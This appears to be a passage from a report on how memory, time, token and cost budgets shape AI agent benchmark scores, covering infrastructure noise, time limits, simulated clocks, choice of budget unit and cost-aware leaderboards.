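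Testers also differ in how they count broken runs. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) counts every failure against the agent, whatever the cause. Buchanan and colleagues left setup failures out of their analysis of why agents fail, which removed about 27% of the runs. Counting broken runs as failures penalises a model for a faulty server, but leaving them out can inflate its score, because demanding tasks may be the most likely to overload the machine.

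Even a few disrupted runs can affect a score, depending on whether they are left out or counted as failures. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0% if the other 23 were left out and 66.8% if they counted as failures.

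### Looser limits on memory and processors

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment in which the company varied the computing resources for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processor capacity each task should have. Anthropic had used this amount as both a guaranteed minimum and a maximum, and its system ended any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, and the scores did not match the official leaderboard, which used a more lenient system.

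Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness with six settings, from strict enforcement to no limits at all.

| Limit | Failures of the setup | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, not significant |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher, p < 0.01 |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. This barely raised the score, because most of the runs that had crashed were not on track to reach a correct solution.

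Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while setup failures fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some agents start by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under tight limits, this uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes far less memory. Scores therefore depend more on using few resources when limits are tight and on using large resources well when they are loose.

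Hardware and time limits could change which of two models ranks higher, but the experiment does not show this happening. Suppose one model scores 60% with strict limits and 66% without limits, while another scores 62% and 68%. The second is better in both settings, but the first would appear to be 4 points ahead if only it ran without limits. The 6-point spread for one Claude model is evidence that unequal setups can mislead in this way. Anthropic found that its other models were affected in the same direction but by different amounts, so the gap between two models could also depend on which limits are used, even if both models get the same ones.

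The effect also depends on the benchmark. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and on 227 of them, with ten runs of each, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Ordinary variation between runs can be as large as the effects of hardware and time limits. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) analysed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run was used. Repeating the test averages out this variation but does not remove the advantage of a larger machine. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

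Gupta and colleagues extended the comparison to other companies' models, running 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with and without the benchmark's memory and time limits. Removing both limits raised scores by roughly 5% to 10%, though the comparison cannot separate the effect of memory from that of time.

They also point out that most companies publish scores obtained within the benchmark's limits, while the published scores for Alibaba's Qwen models come from runs without those limits. Comparing these figures directly gives Qwen an advantage that may be larger than the gap between models ranked next to each other.

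### Time limits up to 32 times as long

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed runs had reached the time limit. The share was 68% with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI. The two harnesses ran different models, so these figures do not show which harness is faster.

Of the runs that timed out, 11.8% still passed, because the tests check whatever files the agent has left behind. The others would not necessarily have passed with more time, since the agent may have been stuck.

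To find out how much the limits mattered, the team reran some of the agents with up to 32 times as much time. Few runs then timed out, except those of the smallest models, and the agents had ample time for most of the tasks they still failed to solve.

The comparison between harnesses changed the most. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, a simple harness that works with many models. The longer limit closed this gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mainly helped these models finish sooner, rather than solve tasks they could not solve in Terminus-2.

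A company choosing a harness for GPT-5.4 should therefore prefer Codex if it needs results quickly. If it can wait, it has little reason to prefer either harness based on the scores. The standard limit also makes comparisons between models less reliable, because a slow harness can lower a model's score by many points relative to a rival tested in a fast one.

The evidence on model rankings is weaker. Buchanan and colleagues plotted the share of tasks that each of six combinations of model and harness solved at least once as the budget grew. GLM-5.1, from Z.ai, reached a high share with much less time and fewer tokens than the others. On version 2.0, GPT-5.4 seems to have overtaken it at the largest budgets. On the repaired version 2.1, GLM-5.1 solved eight more tasks and finished ahead. A reversal at larger budgets may therefore come partly from faulty tasks.

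The Terminal-Bench team has tried to make time matter less in later versions of the benchmark. For version 4.0, the team used Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that do not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A limit that doesn't affect one model can therefore lower another's score. The team treats any change in resources as a new major version of the benchmark, which requires rerunning all agents.

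### Cutting off finished runs

Rerunning every agent at several time limits takes a lot of compute. It takes less to record when each run finished and count that run as a failure under any shorter limit. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for three open models on four benchmarks whose questions have definite answers, such as mathematics problems. Each model was tested directly without tools and in three harnesses, OpenClaw, OpenCode and ZeroClaw.

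The original limit was 9,300 seconds (about two and a half hours). Zhou and colleagues re-scored the runs at 17 shorter limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and way of working, at least one shorter limit preserved 99% of the original accuracy. This is unsurprising because the average run took 9 to 11 minutes. For questions like these, many generous limits give nearly the same scores.

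Zhou and colleagues also report that the four ways of working ranked in the same order across different limits. But they checked this only at limits where all four kept at least 99% of their accuracy. Such small changes in scores rarely alter a ranking, so the result is poor evidence about tight limits.

The running times suggest that tight limits would affect the four unequally. These are averages over nine combinations of model and benchmark.

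| | Half of runs finish within | 90% of runs finish within |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 429 seconds | 1,124 seconds |
| OpenClaw | 265 seconds | 1,635 seconds |
| OpenCode | 217 seconds | 1,450 seconds |
| ZeroClaw | 259 seconds | 1,190 seconds |

A five-minute limit would cut off more than half of the runs without tools in a typical case, but fewer than half of the runs in each harness. A 20-minute limit would cut off the most runs for OpenClaw and the fewest for the model without tools. Whether this would change the ranking depends on how many of the runs cut off were correct.

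### Telling agents the limit before they start

Re-scoring assumes that an agent with less time would have done the same things until time ran out. That is plausible if the agent does not know the limit, but an agent that knows it may plan around it, much like a search method that takes its budget as an input.

Cole and colleagues ran the agents separately for each time limit and told them in advance how long they had. The full limits are 4 to 18 hours per task. Six models were also run with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full one, which is less than four minutes for an eight-hour task. A score of 0% corresponds to the solution the agent receives at the start, and 100% to an estimate of what is attainable.

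| Share of the full time limit | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 8.1% | 2.9% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 1/32 | 14.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| 1/8 | 27.6% | 22.1% | 26.6% | 14.4% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| 1/4 | 32.3% | 34.1% | 32.1% | 21.4% | 8.7% | 6.4% |
| 1/2 | 38.6% | 43.5% | 37.2% | 31.6% | 9.6% | 9.2% |
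| Full | 44.2% | 54.6% | 41.2% | 41.6% | 12.4% | 11.8% |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full one. At the full limit, Fable leads by 10.4 points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 17.1). Astra's lead at the lower limits does not depend on a few unusual tasks, since Fable does better on at most 4 of the 26 tasks at a sixteenth of the full limit and below. At the full limit, Fable does better on 16.

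Only three of the 15 pairs of models change order between the shortest and longest time limits. Fable overtakes both GPT models, and Opus overtakes Sol, though its final lead of 0.4 points is far too small to be meaningful. The two weakest models stay at the bottom throughout.

The GPT models used nearly all of the available time at every limit, while Fable used 82% to 88% and Opus 60% to 75%. At the shortest limit, 90% of Astra's runs were still going when time ran out, compared with 27% of Fable's and 1% of Opus's. A faster server might therefore have raised Astra's score at that limit, and a slower one might have reduced its lead.

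The most direct evidence that agents plan around a stated time limit comes from Cole and colleagues, who tested Opus on two tasks. Doubling the stated limit from four hours to eight raised its score by 14.3 points in designing an electric aircraft and by 7.1 points in forecasting storm surges. No run reached its limit, so running out of time does not explain the lower scores in the four-hour runs.

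The aircraft task allows an agent twelve test flights. Opus typically made its last flight after 51 minutes when it had four hours, and after 79 minutes when it had eight. It did less work between flights when it had less time. Under either limit, it usually stopped soon after the last flight, often with hours left.

Re-scoring the eight-hour runs with a four-hour cut-off would have missed most of this effect. 38 of the 48 aircraft design runs and 40 of the 48 forecasting runs finished within four hours, so their scores would not have changed.

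On two other tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging the parts of a program in memory, a cut-off would have worked well. Cole and colleagues found that the unfinished solutions halfway through long runs scored about the same as the final results of runs given half the time. On the aircraft task, GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours and got the same score whether the stated limit was eight hours or sixteen.

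A time limit that no agent reaches can therefore still affect scores if the agents know about it. This complicates Terminal-Bench 4.0's approach, because the absence of timeouts does not prove that the limit has no effect.

More time also helped more than a second attempt in these tests. On five tasks, Opus and Sol worked either once with the full time or twice with half the time per attempt. When they made two attempts, they submitted the result that did better on the examples they could see. The long run scored 5.7 points higher on average, and the two short runs did not clearly win on any task.

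### Simulated clocks

Some tests cannot simply give the agent more time, because events happen while it works. Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE), for example, simulates apps such as email and a calendar, and a new message may arrive before the agent has dealt with the last one. If the test runs in real time, an agent on a slow server misses more of these events.

A simulated clock can remove this effect. The environment pauses while the model writes, then moves its clock forward by an amount that depends on the text instead of on the server:

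simulated time = tokens written ÷ a fixed number of tokens per second.

At a fixed rate of 50 tokens per second, a 3,000-token answer takes one simulated minute. A fast server may produce it in 20 seconds and a congested one in five minutes, but the next email arrives at the same point in the agent's work. So another laboratory can repeat the test later on different machines and get comparable results.

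The result still depends on the chosen rate. Suppose a message needs a reply within 30 seconds, and model X writes 2,000 tokens before it replies while model Y writes 5,000.

| | Model X | Model Y | Replies in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rate of 100 tokens per second | 20 seconds | 50 seconds | X |
| Own rates of 40 and 200 tokens per second | 50 seconds | 25 seconds | Y |

A shared rate rewards short answers and ignores that small models often generate text faster than large ones. Separate rates include that difference, but someone has to measure them, and they go out of date when a provider upgrades its servers.

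A clock based only on tokens also leaves out the time that commands take, so it can make a slower run look faster. On the 2026 problems of the AIME mathematics competition, Zhou and colleagues found that one Qwen model wrote 24.6% fewer tokens in OpenCode than without tools, but took 49.6% longer. Differences between the servers may explain part of the extra time, since the runs were not all done under the same conditions.

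A clock that leaves out the time commands take to run would omit more for the Claude models on OWE-Bench, which spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish when the limits were long. A fairer clock would add time for each command, either a fixed amount or the time the command takes on a reference machine. A fixed amount is easy to reproduce, but it counts an hour-long calculation the same as opening a file.

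### Tasks that will not wait

Scores should include speed when a late result is less useful. An agent that answers phone calls has to reply before the caller hangs up, and one that defends a computer network has to act before an attacker has copied the data. Tests for such uses should count a correct answer that comes too late as a failure.

The test should then run on the servers and machines the agent will use in practice, with their usual delays. The result describes the whole service, so it may change when the provider adds servers, even if the model stays the same. A model that fails because of a slow server might pass on a faster one, and a buyer would want to know that before rejecting it.

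Speed matters little in most Terminal-Bench and OWE-Bench tasks. A program that compiles after 40 minutes is usually as useful as one that compiles after 30, so the time limits mainly keep the cost of testing down. If a tester wants to know what a model can do, server delays should not count against the model.

Many real tasks fall between these cases. A programmer waiting for an agent to fix a fault loses a little with every minute, but no deadline makes the fix worthless. A single time limit suits such tasks poorly because a fix that arrives one minute late counts as a complete failure, and finishing early earns no credit. Reporting the score at several limits lets the programmer decide how long to wait for a better result.

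## Which budget should be held equal when AI systems are compared?

No single unit suits every comparison, and the choice of unit can decide which model wins. Suppose that models P and Q reach the same accuracy on a test, with these averages per task:

| | P | Q | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10,000 | 30,000 | P |
| Cost, at $5 (P) and $1 (Q) per million tokens | $0.05 | $0.03 | Q |
| Time, at 50 (P) and 200 (Q) tokens per second | 200 seconds | 150 seconds | Q |

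The last two results depend on prices and servers as well as on the models. If Q's provider raised its price to $2 per million, Q would cost $0.06, which is more than P. If P ran on servers twice as fast, it would finish in 100 seconds, sooner than Q.

Real models differ in the same way. Of three models from late 2025, the one that used the fewest tokens cost the most to test. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* gives the figures for running them through the Intelligence Index, a set of tests compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens and cost $1,498, Gemini 3 Pro used 92 million and cost $1,201, and GPT-5.1 used 81 million and cost $859.

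### What each unit measures

| Unit | What it measures | Who can observe it | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Users, from the provider's counts | How the model splits text into tokens |
| Money | What the user pays | Users, from the bill | Prices, discounts and stored input |
| Computing operations | Arithmetic the model performs | The developer, or anyone if the model is open | The model's size and design |
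| Wall-clock time | How long the user waits | Anyone with a clock | Hardware and server traffic |

A token count is unclear unless readers know whether it includes input. A harness usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so an agent reads the same text many times. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model read 1.68 billion tokens on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort and wrote 54.3 million, about a thirtieth as many. McFadyen's team counted input and output together, while Artificial Analysis usually reports output alone, so their token figures are not comparable.

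A budget in money counts input and output at their actual prices, but the price of input varies. Providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. At those prices, its run on the index would cost about $19,500 with no cached input and $4,400 if all the input were cached, excluding the surcharge for storing it. To estimate a typical cost, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses live measurements of how much input each model's provider usually caches, instead of the share cached during the test.

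Discounts can change which of two models costs less per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported that, without its promotional price, Sonnet 5 would cost more per task than the higher-scoring Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists two models at $0.00, although running them still costs money.

Cost comparisons also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a 20% price cut from the previous version, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk, reports a 10- to 100-fold fall in the cost of a given level of performance within 6 to 18 months.

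The number of computing operations does not depend on prices or server traffic. A common estimate is two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning one the model uses for that token. If P has 100 billion active parameters and Q has 20 billion, P needs 2,000 trillion operations for its 10,000 tokens and Q needs 1,200 trillion for its 30,000. If Q had 40 billion active parameters, it would need 2,400 trillion, more than P. Outsiders usually cannot make this calculation for the leading models, because companies such as OpenAI do not disclose how large their models are. The estimate also leaves out moving data through memory, which often limits how fast a model can generate text.

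The reported time per task can change even when the model and its answers stay the same. Artificial Analysis lists 19.2 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the English version of its page, 22.2 on the Korean version and 23.3 on the Japanese version. The token counts are identical, and the difference comes entirely from the measured speeds, which are 45, 39 and 37 tokens per second. The firm measures speed repeatedly, so the three versions probably date from different times. It calculates time per task by dividing output tokens by the current speed, which leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for commands to finish.

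### Choosing a unit for the question

A buyer needs the best performance at a given cost. P and Q are equally accurate, but P costs two thirds more, so a buyer who pays per token should choose Q. A comparison at equal tokens would favour P. If customers are waiting for the answer, the buyer also needs a time limit, measured on the servers that will handle the requests.

The choice is harder when the better model costs more. Suppose one model solves 60% of tasks at $1 per attempt and another solves 70% at $3. Over ten tasks, the second solves one more on average and costs $20 more, so it is worth buying only if a solved task is worth more than $20. Li and colleagues use the same reasoning when they add a penalty for the evaluations a search uses to its remaining error. In their main experiments, using the whole evaluation budget counts as much as ten times the average starting error. That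 weight strongly favours stopping early, and a user with cheap evaluations would choose a lower weight.

A safety evaluator may need to know whether a well-funded user could get a model to do something dangerous, such as attack a company's network. Holding the budget equal between models matters less here than making it large enough. If the model fails with 1 million tokens but succeeds with 50 million, a test capped at 1 million makes it look safer than it is.

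The low end of the curve matters too, because it shows what people with little money could do. Money is a better unit than tokens for this purpose. An attack that takes 100 million tokens costs $1,000 at $10 per million and $100 at $1 per million, so a price cut lets more people afford it even if the model has not changed.

A researcher comparing methods wants to know what caused a difference. To compare two harnesses, they can run the same model on the same servers with the same token limit. The price per token and the way text is split into tokens are then identical, though one harness may still take longer to run commands. Computing operations are a better unit for comparing two model designs, because a lower price may reflect a provider's discount rather than the design. Both designs also need the same training data and a similar amount of training. Nobody outside the companies that make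 closed models can arrange this for those models, so a comparison between them can show which product is better but rarely why.

### The AI Security Institute's recommendations

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make three recommendations for testing advanced models:

- Testers should report performance over a range of budgets. Where possible, they should also separate the gains from solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably and solving them with less computation.
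- They should document and justify the rules of the test, including how many answers a model may submit and whether it learns if they are correct.
- To track progress, they should compare older and newer models under the same rules and at the same budgets, over a wide range.

Published tests are far from meeting the third recommendation. Some limit turns or running time, so the team estimated how many tokens its own runs had used when they reached those limits. For SWE-Bench Pro, typical budgets ranged from 473,000 to 16 million tokens, a factor of 34. For TerminalBench, they ranged from 932,000 to 7.3 million. A newer model could therefore beat an older model's published score partly because its testers allowed it many times more tokens.

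The recommendation to match budgets does not specify the unit. McFadyen and colleagues match total tokens, which shows how well each generation of models uses them. But if tokens get cheaper, a chart that compares models at equal tokens understates how much more a user can do for the same money.

The main objection to testing over a wide range of budgets is the expense. On SWE-Bench Pro, the team ran each of 100 tasks ten times, with up to 30 million tokens per run. This could have used 30 billion tokens per model, or $30,000 at an average of $1 per million. The total was lower because most runs ended early. McFadyen and colleagues accept that wide ranges are costly but call them necessary for distinguishing a curve that has nearly levelled off from one still rising.

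Measuring a full performance curve need not take much more compute than testing at the largest budget. The tester can read the results for smaller budgets from the same long runs, unless the model plans around a stated limit. In that case, separate runs at the full budget, half of it, a quarter and so on together use less than twice the compute of testing at the full budget alone.

The tester still has to decide how large the largest budget should be. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast the score is still rising at the limit:

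growth per tenfold increase = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log10(2).

Under one rule, growth of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget counts as weak. If a score rises from 60% to 62% over the last doubling of the budget, that is 6.6 points per tenfold increase, and a larger budget would probably help. If it rises to only 60.2%, the growth is 0.7 points, and the tester might stop. Some search methods improve again after a long stall, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit.

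### Reports that show the budget

The simplest way to keep the budget visible is to plot the share of tasks solved by each budget. Suppose that models R and S need these amounts to solve five tasks:

| Task | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 |
| 2 | $2 | $4 |
| 3 | $3 | $9 |
| 4 | $20 | $10 |
| 5 | Not solved | $40 |

At $3 per task, R solves 60% of tasks and S solves 20%. At $10, S solves 80% and R solves 60%, and at $40, S solves 100% and R solves 80%. A comparison at only one of these budgets would not show that the better system depends on the budget.

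A performance profile compares each model with the one that needed the smallest budget on each task. Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced this method in 2002 to compare optimisation software. For any factor f, the profile gives the share of tasks that a model solves with at most f times the smallest budget any model needed. R needs the smallest budget on three of the five tasks, so its profile starts at 60% for f = 1, while S starts at 40%. At f = 2, both reach 80%. At f = 3, S reaches 100% and R stays at 80%.

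Performance profiles prevent a few expensive tasks from dominating the comparison, as they would in an average cost. But they leave out the actual amounts, so paying $2 instead of $1 counts the same as paying $40 instead of $20. They also depend on which other models are included. Suppose a third model solves tasks 1 and 2 for $0.10 each and fails the rest. R is now the cheapest only on task 3, so its value at f = 1 falls to 20%, while S stays at 40%. Their order has reversed, although neither model has changed. In the plot of tasks solved by each budget, adding a model does not change the other models' curves.

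Tasks with partial credit need more than one target. In the simulated network attack with 32 steps, for example, a tester can treat each step as a target and plot the share of targets reached within each budget, averaged over runs. But an average of 16 steps could mean that every run reached step 16, or that half the runs completed the attack and the other half achieved nothing. A safety evaluator would find the second result much more worrying. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* distinguishes the two cases by keeping a separate probability for each combination of budget and quality. The share of targets reached is the average of those probabilities, so it contains less information.

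Every curve also needs an uncertainty band. With only 12 FrontierMath problems, for example, the standard error of a score could be as large as 14 points, and rerunning the same 12 would not remove the error that comes from the choice of problems. When two models attempt the same tasks, the most useful band is the one around the difference between their scores, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both.

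A plot of score against cost shows each model as a point, or as several points if it has several effort settings. The models that no other model beats on both score and cost form the Pareto frontier, and a buyer can ignore the rest. The frontier can change if the plot uses output tokens instead of cost. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai on the frontier for cost per task. GPT-6 Astra dominated the frontier for output tokens, which also included Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

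### PolarBear

Wurth and colleagues apply the idea of a Pareto frontier to time. Their procedure, PolarBear, keeps every search method that no single rival beats at every point in time. It has four steps:

1. Run all the remaining methods on a batch of randomly chosen problems and rank their best results so far at each point in time.
2. Use the rankings to estimate a rating for each method at each time. The chance that A beats B is A's rating divided by the sum of the two ratings, so ratings of 0.6 and 0.2 give A a 75% chance.
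3. Drop any method that is almost certainly worse than some rival throughout. The experiments required 99% certainty.
4. Repeat until the order of every remaining pair is clear or the two are practically equal, with each winning 45% to 55% of the time.

In one experiment, PolarBear reduced seven methods to four. One of the four was never the most likely winner, but PolarBear kept it because no single other method beat it throughout. By dropping weak methods early, PolarBear used 172 million evaluations, compared with 420 million for running all seven to the end on 1,000 problems.

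Another experiment set budgets in wall-clock time, from 0.1 to 30 seconds, on problems with typically about 240 numbers per solution. It compared random search with seven versions of CMA-ES that differ in how they adapt their search directions. The two versions that require the least computation did best. The version that adjusts each dimension separately was better for budgets below about 10 seconds, and the version that does not adapt its directions at all was better above that. The more elaborate versions did not improve the search enough to make up for their extra computing time. Wurth and colleagues stress that this result may not hold for other problems or hardware.

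PolarBear uses only the order of the results and ignores how much they differ. Wurth and colleagues argue that the difference between 47.3 and 52.1 has no clear meaning on an unfamiliar problem, because nobody knows how hard it is to gain those 4.8 points. Putting all problems on a common scale requires the best and worst possible values, which are often unknown. If researchers use the best and worst observed values instead, adding a new method can change every method's score.

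Ignoring the size of a lead can change the conclusion. In the experiment with seven methods, two of them cross at about 15,000 evaluations on conventional curves that take size into account, but at about 30,000 in PolarBear, which ignores it. A user with a budget of 20,000 evaluations would therefore choose a different method depending on which analysis they used.

The case for using only rankings is weaker for most AI tests, where a lead of 10 percentage points has a clear meaning. Tasks that a model either passes or fails also produce many ties. PolarBear handles a tie by counting all possible orders equally, which can slow the calculation considerably.

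A tester can apply the same rule to average scores instead of rankings. In the OWE-Bench results at six time limits, Claude Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 at every limit, and GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-6.1 Sol at all but one, where they tie. The two weakest models are behind at every limit. If we ignore the tie and the uncertainty in the scores, the shortlist is Astra for short limits and Fable for long ones.

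### Leaderboards that report cost and effort

Artificial Analysis does not hold the budget equal in its Intelligence Index. Models without a reasoning mode can write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while each reasoning model can write as much as its developer allows. The firm instead publishes what each model used. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost, time and output tokens per task for every model in June. It also lists each effort setting separately, as in these results for GPT-6 Astra:

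| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million |

The model's headline score is 57, but it scores 52 at its default effort setting, medium. Raising the effort from high to extra high uses 26% more tokens without raising the rounded score. Even within one model, the different kinds of budget do not grow in proportion. From the lowest setting to the highest, the cost per task rises 4.4 times, from $1.42 to $6.24, while output tokens rise 5.3 times and minutes per task 6.2 times.

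These figures also let readers separate a model's price from its token use. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the two models scored the same on the Intelligence Index, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so most of the difference must come from how many tokens they used and how much of their input was cached.

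AA-Briefcase, a test from the same firm, measures how well agents complete office work in long business projects. The Decoder reported these costs per task:

| Model and effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $22.30 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | $17.79 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | $14.26 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | $10.41 |

All three settings of Opus 5 ranked above Fable 5, so a buyer could get better results for less than half the cost. At medium effort, Opus 5 had an Elo of 1,470, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort (1,505). At low effort it had 1,223, slightly behind GLM-5.2 at maximum effort (1,254). If Opus 5 had been listed at only one setting, its rank against these rivals would have depended on which setting the firm chose. The limit of 500 turns per task probably had little effect on the ranking, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 averaged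 only 76 to 103 turns at its three highest settings.

Smaller sites also reuse such results. *LLM Benchmark Results* averages an older version of the Intelligence Index with an index from Vals AI, another testing organisation, and plots the combined score against cost and speed. This average describes a single product only if both organisations tested the model at the same effort setting.

Some developers report time alongside their scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times are based on simulated delays, so users may see different ones. A buyer who cares only about score and time should prefer Astra. Which model costs less per task is still unclear, because Astra's tokens were 2.5 times as expensive as Sol's when Astra was released,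 and the time saved does not show how many fewer tokens it used.
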